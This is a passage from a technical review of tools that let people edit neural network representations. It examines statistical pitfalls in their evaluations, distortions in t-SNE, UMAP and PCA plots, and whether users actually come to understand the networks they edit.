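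The ultrasound experiment gives some reason for this suspicion. Hinterreiter and colleagues trained both copies of their classifier at a learning rate of 0.1, whereas the benchmark's search yielded a rate of about 0.0024 for the bird collection, which is of similar size. The networks differ, and the ultrasound batches were larger (100 images against 8), which usually calls for a higher rate. Still, nobody knows how well the unedited copy would have done at a better learning rate.

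### How much scores vary by chance

A random seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices, including the network's starting weights and the order of the training pictures. Two runs that differ only in their seed give different scores. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) reports that ten runs of a small network on CIFAR-10 averaged 85.84 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.87 points. That average is almost the same as the accuracy of HILL's unedited network.

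If σ is the standard deviation between runs, the difference between two single runs has a variance of $2\sigma^2$, so the difference must exceed about $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, or 2.4 points here, to be significant at the 5 per cent level. By chance alone, the best of 14 runs would lie about 1.5 points above the average, close to the 1.6 points that Geissler and colleagues report for their best participant. Their runs probably varied less, however, since all the participants started from a partly trained network, and even the worst run beat the baseline.

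The variation differs greatly between tasks. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites a standard deviation of only 0.1 points for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with half a point between the best and worst of 50 seeds. *Persuasion Index* (2026) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa ten times on each of two text collections, and accuracy had a standard deviation of 13.9 points on one and 2.2 on the other.

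A run can score better on a test set without producing a better network. Jordan (2023) found in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* that standard CIFAR-10 and ImageNet runs differ noticeably in accuracy on their test sets but hardly at all in expected accuracy on new pictures from the same source. Seeds that did well on one set of test pictures did no better, on average, on another. This finding probably doesn't hold for the small network from 2017. If its runs had been equally good and had made independent errors on 10,000 test pictures, the standard deviation of their accuracy would have been at most 0.35 points.

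Experiments often use three seeds, which is rarely enough to show that a small difference is real. In *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026), versions of an image classifier differed by 0.13 points or less on average over three seeds, but the 95 per cent intervals extended between 0.7 and 1.8 points either way. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) proposes a stricter test, which runs both methods with the same seeds and calculates how often randomly flipping the signs of the differences would give as large an average. With three seeds, no gain of 0.5 to 2 points passed. This is partly because three differences have only eight patterns of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.25. A value below 0.05 requires at least six seeds.

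### How choosing the best run inflates its score

Suppose a person compares several versions of a network on the same validation images and reports the highest score. If every version has a true accuracy of 80 per cent, each version's score has a standard error of 4 percentage points on 100 images and 0.4 points on 10,000. The table shows how far the highest score exceeds 80 per cent on average, if the versions make independent errors.

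| Versions compared | Inflation with 100 images | Inflation with 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 10 | 6.2 points | 0.6 points |
| 60 | 9.3 points | 0.9 points |

Real versions of a network make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the inflation. A correlation of 0.75 between their scores would halve it. The household-waste and head-pose datasets in SpaceEditing had about 100 validation images each, so checking the validation score even a few times could produce an apparent gain of two points.

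Schneider and colleagues measured the effect in searches of 500 trials. With 500 examples, a fifth of them held out for validation, they estimate from a statistical model that the neural network chosen by the search has a validation accuracy almost five points above its test accuracy. With 5,000 examples, the gap is about two points. Repeated cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the validation set, narrows the gap about as much without more data, but it requires many more training runs.

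A search can still choose well when the score is inflated, because the ranking of the settings may still be right. In about 60 per cent of the searches, none of the settings that had ranked first earlier in the search would have done better on the test data. But about 10 per cent of the searches ended with settings that were worse than the default or the first ones tried. People who repeatedly edit a network and check its score run the same risk, though they check the score fewer times.

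A separate test set removes this inflation if it is large enough. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) examined 347 papers from a leading conference. The median classification paper reported a one-point lead in accuracy, and the median test set, where there was one, had 500 images. Confirming such a lead would take at least eight times as many. In 86 per cent of the classification papers, they estimated a probability of more than 5 per cent that the winning method was not better. The editing studies are therefore no worse than much of the field in this respect.

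### The settings that editing adds

Editing does not avoid hyperparameters. Each tool keeps the usual ones and adds its own:

- In the ultrasound method, someone has to choose the weight of the edit loss, the layer, the perplexity and size of the projection network, and the classes to which the edit loss applies.
- SpaceEditing adds two loss weights, a margin, the number of neighbours and the projection method.
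- HILL has the weight α, the weight of the scale term and the epochs at which people intervene.

The tools' developers tuned at least some of their additions. Hinterreiter and colleagues tried several weights and found that the output of the last layer worked best for convolutional networks. Geissler and colleagues experimented with α before settling on 0.5. Neither team reports tuning the unedited network, so the comparisons have the same imbalance that the small-data benchmark found elsewhere.

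These settings also take a lot of work to search. A program can store the positions a person chose and retrain with ten different loss weights overnight. But if it changes the layer or the projection, the dots move and the person has to edit again. Trying three layers with three projections would take nine editing sessions for one network.

### Human minutes and machine minutes

SpaceEditing's participants practiced for ten minutes, then edited for 20 to 45 minutes. The recordings of HILL's 14 sessions total ten and a half hours, or about 22 minutes per person for each network.

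*94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) describes methods that train a network to 94 per cent accuracy in 3.29 seconds, or 96 per cent in 46.3 seconds, on one A100 graphics processor. In the same 22 minutes, leaving aside start-up time, that processor could train about 400 networks to 94 per cent or 28 to 96 per cent. The best network in the HILL study reached 87.3 per cent. The comparison favours conventional training, because specialists spent years developing such methods and Geissler and colleagues deliberately chose a network with room to improve, but it shows that conventional training could still have raised accuracy considerably.

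The bronzes are a fairer case because no one has spent years developing training recipes for them. In the small-data benchmark, an older V100 processor trained a ResNet-50 at 189 images per second. At that speed, an epoch of 400 images takes about two seconds, so the archaeologist's 45 minutes would allow about 60 retraining runs of 20 epochs each. A random search with that many runs has a 95 per cent chance of trying at least one of the best 5 per cent of settings. SpaceEditing's ResNet18 is smaller and should train faster. Someone still has to choose the ranges for the search, which requires some knowledge of training but no expertise in bronzes.

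### A fair comparison

No published study seems to have compared editing a representation with a tuned baseline at equal cost. Such a study could train networks from different seeds to the same point and make three copies of each:

- One copy trains further without an edit, on a schedule with a falling learning rate, for as many epochs as the edited copy.
- An automatic search tunes another copy's learning rate, weight decay and schedule. It may use the processor for as long as the person spends editing and waiting, and the final run has the same number of extra epochs.
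- A person edits the remaining copy. The team fixes the edit loss, layer and projection beforehand on other networks, or counts the time spent on them as part of the cost.

A comparison can't give editing and hyperparameter search both equal time and an equal number of checks against the validation data, because a search can check 60 settings while a person checks four arrangements. The search should therefore run twice, once with four trials and once with as many as fit into the person's time. Comparing editing with the four-trial search would test whether a person learns more from each score, and comparing it with the longer search would test which method works better in the same amount of time.

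The number of seeds needed depends on the smallest gain worth detecting. With a standard deviation of 0.87 points, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-point gain takes about 14 pairs of independent runs, and a gain of 1.6 points takes about seven. Copies that share a starting point should differ less by chance, so fewer pairs might be enough. Noisier training needs more seeds. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) estimates that it takes 43 to detect a five-point gap between two reinforcement-learning methods. Each seed also needs a new edit, because an arrangement of representations is specific to one network. At 45 minutes each, 14 edits would take an expert ten and a half hours.

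The team should set aside several thousand test images and use them only once, at the end. The small-data benchmark comes close to this design for automatic methods. On each dataset, it gave every method the same number of trials, tuned all settings together and averaged 30 final runs on separate test images.

### When the validation data share the spurious signal

Tuning cannot remove a spurious signal that also appears in the validation data, as the SHIFT biographies showed. Schneider and colleagues define the aim of tuning as good performance on new observations from the same source as the training data, and a network that uses the signal is better by this definition.

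Removing the gender features lowered accuracy from 99.3 to 92.5 per cent on the two groups in the training biographies, so a hyperparameter search scored on those groups would choose the original classifier. On the two groups missing from the training biographies, the edit raised accuracy from 24.5 to 84.5 per cent.

If a share $s$ of the validation biographies came from those other groups, the two classifiers would tie when

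$$99.3 - 74.8\,s = 92.5 - 8.0\,s,$$

which gives $s \approx 0.10$. Below about 10 per cent, average accuracy still favours the classifier that relies on gender. Above that, an ordinary search would reject it without anyone looking at a feature. Scoring the worst group separately would reveal the problem with fewer examples, but someone has to know which groups to separate.

Tuning is therefore a real alternative to editing when people have examples that break the link, as they apparently did in the pneumonia experiment by Viviano and colleagues, where the signal was reversed in the validation data. Without such examples, a person has to supply the information that gender should not count, for example by disabling a feature. Dragging points towards the clusters of their recorded classes doesn't supply it, because this only repeats the labels.

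## What editing teaches people about the network

SpaceEditing and HILL present their tools as ways to understand a network as well as control it. Understanding can mean at least three things here. A person may feel that the network has become clearer, be able to describe what it represents (such as which classes lie close together or what a hidden feature detects), or be able to predict how an edit will change its answers. Someone who has watched clusters move for half an hour can easily feel that the network is clearer without being able to predict what an edit will do.

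HILL's questionnaires measured whether people felt they understood the network. FIND's word-cloud test measured how well they could describe it, by comparing their answers with the network's weights. SHIFT's raters scored how interpretable each feature seemed, which falls somewhere between the two. The archaeologist who used SpaceEditing correctly expected the network to confuse two neighbouring periods, but he knew this from studying bronzes rather than from using the tool.

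None of these teams reports asking users to predict an edit's effect and then checking the prediction. The indirect evidence is mixed. Hinterreiter and colleagues moved the heart clusters to improve two classes in particular, and recall for one of them fell from 46 to 28 per cent. In the film-review experiment by Wu, Weld and Heer, people removed the words they thought unhelpful, and the classifiers did no better on new reviews. FIND's ratings did indicate which features the network's performance depended on most, though the researchers, not the raters, drew that inference.

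In *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026) survey ways to interact with a network's internals. They point out that explanations of AI systems can change people's trust and comprehension, but often barely affect how well people perform a task or whether they trust the system only when it deserves it.

### Merged points and torn clusters

People who edit by moving points get most of their information from a flat picture, which can mislead them in two opposite ways.

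Suppose a layer produces three uncorrelated numbers for each photograph, and the third varies least. A two-dimensional PCA plot then shows the first two and drops the third. A truck at (4, 2, 3) and a car at (4, 2.5, −3) are about 6 units apart in the layer's space but only 0.5 apart on the plot. A second truck at (6, 2, 3) is 2 units from the first in both, so the plot makes the car look like the first truck's closest neighbour. If the classifier labels a photograph "truck" whenever the third number is positive, it gets all three right, but a user looking at the plot sees two overlapping classes and may try to separate them.

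Suppose the points lie on the surface of a tube with a radius of 1, which can be flattened by slitting it lengthwise and unrolling it. Two points at the same height, 5 degrees either side of the slit, are 2 sin 5°, or 0.17, apart in a straight line. After unrolling, they are 350 degrees of arc apart, or 6.1. A class that straddles the slit therefore appears as two clusters at opposite edges of the plot, and a user may conclude that the network has separated the class into two groups.

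The second kind of error is tearing. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024) found that t-SNE and UMAP produce discontinuous maps, in which a tiny change to a picture's feature vector can make its dot jump. One kind of discontinuity exaggerates the gaps between clusters, and another creates local structure that isn't in the data.

A plot that shows each picture as a single dot can also hide some of the picture's neighbours. In *When One Point Is Not Enough*, van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2026) trained a classifier on photographs of house numbers and plotted 5,000 of its feature vectors with UMAP. One "1" that the network had misread as a "7" appeared only among the sevens, although its feature vector was also close to a group of ones. They warn that an analyst could think the classifier was confident in its mistake. In an editing tool, the user would think the picture had to move across the whole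 plot, when it may already have been near the border between the two classes. They propose drawing such a picture twice, once in each neighbourhood.

Better drawing methods can reduce these errors but not eliminate them. Suppose one picture resembles several others that do not resemble each other, and the plot must place similar pictures less than 1 unit apart and dissimilar ones at least 1 unit apart. Any two of the others must then lie more than 60 degrees apart as seen from the first, so at most five fit around it on a flat plot. In 512 dimensions there is room for at least 1,024, two along each axis. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, proved that for nearly all possible patterns of neighbours, the number of dimensions a faithful plot needs grows with the logarithm of the number of points. Grouping the points into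 clear clusters does not generally remove this requirement. A trained classifier's feature vectors are far from a random pattern, so the proof doesn't show how bad any particular plot will be.

### How much of the neighbourhood survives

That has to be measured. If $O$ is the average share of a point's $k$ nearest neighbours that are still among its $k$ nearest on the plot, and $c = k/(n-1)$ is the share expected by chance among $n$ points, then

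$$\frac{O-c}{1-c}$$

is 1 for a perfect plot and about 0 for a random one. Han (2026), in *Quantifying local and global fidelity of nonlinear embeddings*, computed this score for the 70,000 MNIST digits. With $k = 10$, t-SNE scored 0.377 and PCA 0.007. So t-SNE kept fewer than four of a digit's ten nearest neighbours, and PCA, which the sketch tool by Wei and colleagues used, kept almost none. For neighbourhoods covering 30 to 50 per cent of the data, the order reversed, with 0.301 for PCA and 0.187 for t-SNE.

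This fits the usual advice to trust t-SNE for close neighbours and PCA for the overall layout. But Han found that the advice held firmly on only six of twelve large collections and narrowly on three. On two others the difference in layout could have been due to chance, and on the last t-SNE was better at both. UMAP does about as well as t-SNE on close neighbours. *NCP* (2026) reports that, with the best settings for each, neighbourhood preservation over eight collections averaged 0.392 for t-SNE and 0.351 for UMAP. A trained classifier's feature vectors form tighter clusters than most data, so the figures for an editing tool could differ. Neither the SpaceEditing preprint nor the HILL paper reports such a score for its own plot.

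The gaps between classes are even harder to interpret. t-SNE bases its neighbour probabilities on $\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between two points and $\sigma$ is the width of the bell curve, and divides each value by the sum over all the other points. Adding the same constant to every squared distance doesn't change the picture, because it multiplies all these values by the same factor, which cancels in the division.

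Suppose a dataset has two clusters, with points 1 unit apart within a cluster and 3 units apart between clusters. The silhouette score is (3 − 1)/3, or 0.67. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes the distances to 10.05 and 10.44 and the score to 0.04. The clusters have almost vanished, but t-SNE can still draw the same two separate groups. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses this property to prove that nobody can infer the strength of the clustering from the plot alone. It also proves that t-SNE cannot draw even an extreme outlier very far from all the other points. In practice, t-SNE often places outliers inside a cluster, where a user looking for stray pictures to correct would miss them.

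Rerunning UMAP is only a limited safeguard against false structure in its plots. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) ran it up to 1,000 times on each of 31 datasets. On some, the number of visible clusters changed from run to run. But on points drawn at random from a single three-dimensional bell curve, nearly every run gave the same picture, with dense and sparse areas that meant nothing. Adding 1 to 5 per cent noise to the data before each run, then taking each point's median position across the runs, reduced such false structure without much harm to the plot's quality.

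### What analysts read into the plots

Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis. t-SNE appeared in 75 of them and UMAP in 31. Both methods are suited to finding neighbours, outliers and clusters. Researchers also used them to judge how well classes are separated, how dense clusters are and how far apart they are, but both methods distort these properties. About 44 per cent of the papers gave no reason for the choice of method. Three of the 12 practitioners interviewed said they used UMAP because reviewers might criticise a less familiar method.

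People looked at separation and density when they edited. HILL's participants tended to leave a cluster alone if it looked dense and well separated, and most of SpaceEditing's students took tightness as a sign of accuracy. Neither tool uses t-SNE or UMAP, so the distortions those methods introduce may not apply, but the users had no way to check. *Embedding Projector*, an older tool, offers a way. When Smilkov, Reif and colleagues (2016) interviewed engineers and researchers at Google for it, many wanted to inspect a point's nearest neighbours, partly to decide whether to trust the model. Clicking on a dot in the tool therefore brings up a list of its neighbours with their distances. A list computed from the full feature vectors would show a user at once, while editing, that the truck at (4, 2, 3) is not next to the car.

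### One position, many feature vectors

Going from the plot back to the network is even harder. With PCA, a picture's position depends on only two directions out of 512, so its feature vector can change along the other 510 without moving the dot. When someone moves a dot, infinitely many feature vectors would put the picture in the new position, and the edit doesn't specify which one the network should produce.

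In the earlier example of a three-number layer, most trucks might appear around (8, 2) on the plot. A truck at (4, 2, −1) is misclassified because its third number is negative, and the user drags it to (8, 2). The edit loss is zero at (8, 2, 3), among the trucks, but also at (8, 2, −1), where the classifier still outputs "car". Its derivative with respect to the third number is zero everywhere, so the edit does not directly push the network to correct that number. The third number can rise only because of the label or because the shared weights happen to move it too.

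SpaceEditing partly avoids this by using the full feature vectors of the pictures around the new position as its reference. But if most neighbours on the plot are not neighbours in the full feature space, those vectors may be widely scattered, and their average may not resemble any of them.

An inverse projection makes the missing information visible by generating a picture for any position on the plane. Earlier methods produced one picture per position, so all their pictures lay on a single fixed surface in the space of possible pictures. *LCIP* (Wang, Dennig and colleagues, 2026) lets the user move that surface. A small encoder network condenses what the projection lost about a picture into 16 numbers, and a decoder network rebuilds the picture from these numbers and the two coordinates. A third network is trained to predict the coordinates from the 16 numbers, while the encoder is trained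 to make that prediction fail, so that the numbers hold only information missing from the coordinates. On MNIST plotted with t-SNE, the 16 numbers explained about 1 per cent of the variation in position, compared with 89 per cent without the third network.

In one demonstration, Wang and colleagues varied the position and the 16 numbers separately between those of a 0 and a 7. Changing the position changed which digit the decoder drew, and changing the 16 numbers changed the handwriting. A user can also choose a target picture and pull a slider, which replaces the numbers $z$ at a position with

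$$z + \alpha\,(z_{\text{target}} - z).$$

With a slanted 0 as the target, digits all over the plot began to slant as α increased.

An editing tool could borrow this idea from Wang and colleagues, although they did not retrain a classifier. After the user drops a dot, the tool could draw several pictures that fit the new position and let the user pick the one closest to what they mean. The edit would then specify 18 numbers instead of two. This would help an archaeologist who cares about the shape of a bronze as well as its period, provided the decoder draws bronzes well enough for the archaeologist to judge them.

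### Why a tidier picture proves little

After retraining, users of these tools usually see tighter, better separated clusters, but these are weak evidence that an edit improved the network, because the loss rewarded it for producing them. Suppose tidy clusters appear 95 per cent of the time when an edit has improved the network and 90 per cent of the time when it has not. Someone who started with a 50 per cent estimate that the network had improved should raise it to just 51 per cent after seeing tidy clusters. If the network instead passed a test that improved networks pass 80 per cent of the time and others 5 per cent, the estimate should rise to 94 per cent.

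Plots drawn to suit a target can also misrepresent the data. *A Comparative Study of UMAP and Other Dimensionality Reduction Methods* (2026) includes a version of UMAP that arranges the points partly by the values a model should predict. On one data set, this version kept only 3.29 per cent of the test points' 15 nearest neighbours. An editing tool changes the network to match the drawing, but in both cases the layout partly reflects what somebody asked for.

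Clusters of test images are better evidence because nobody moved their dots. But a good embedding response can still accompany a poor performance response, as it did for one of the heart views.

### Testing whether people can predict

Researchers could directly test what participants understand about the network before retraining it. After exploring the plot, participants would see 50 new pictures, half of which the network misclassifies, and say whether the network gets each one right. Someone who guessed would score 32 or more about 3 per cent of the time. But people can often spot a difficult picture just by looking at it, so a second group should do the same task with only the network's accuracy on each class and no plot. The difference between the groups' scores would show how much participants learned from the plot.

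To test whether people can predict the effect of edits, researchers could show them two edits that others had made to the same network and ask which led to higher accuracy on new data. HILL's 14 participants all began with a network trained for 25 epochs, so their first edits to each network would make 91 pairs. The pairs overlap, and each edit would need several retraining runs to separate its effect from chance, but no one would have to make a new edit. If people who had used the tool chose no better than people who had not, the users' sense of understanding would have little to do with how the network responds to correction.

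The same task would work for hidden features. Participants could read the descriptions of two features and say which one's removal would hurt the network's performance more on data from another source.

### Interfaces for experts and for everyone else

Most tools for working with a network's internals assume that the user already knows a lot about networks. Huang, Yeh and colleagues classify such tools by what the user does (inspect, steer or edit), which part of the network they act on, what that part represents, and the purpose. They list 11 examples and conclude that most serve expert auditors, with only three for lay users. The list is illustrative and leaves out SpaceEditing, HILL and FIND, so three in 11 is not an estimate for the whole field.

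All three tools for lay users concern chatbots. TalkTuner shows what a chatbot has inferred about the user, such as demographic attributes, and lets the user change it. Neural Transparency and its successor for longer conversations chart the personality traits a chatbot is likely to express. Users can see these traits but not change them. According to Huang, Yeh and colleagues, lay users generally care more about how confident a model is and what it bases an answer on than about how it works inside. FIND's results with crowd workers suggest that people without training can judge internal features if someone prepares the pictures and asks a simple question, but the workers were supplying judgements for the researchers, not learning about a system they used.

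Experts do not fully understand what a network has learned either. Huang, Yeh and colleagues note that a sparse autoencoder may miss the concepts a network uses, because one concept can split across several features as the autoencoder grows. Steering a model along a direction can change unrelated behaviour, and may not work on inputs unlike those used to find the direction. In a newer approach, a second language model translates a network's internal activity into ordinary text. Its users so far are mainly expert auditors looking for things such as hidden motivations in a model.

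Text of this kind could help far more people understand a network's internals than a plot of 512-dimensional vectors could. It could also make them too confident, because the translating model may describe computations that the network does not perform, as Huang, Yeh and colleagues warn. A fluent sentence about a hidden feature is easier to believe than a word cloud, and readers can check it only by using it to predict what the network will do.
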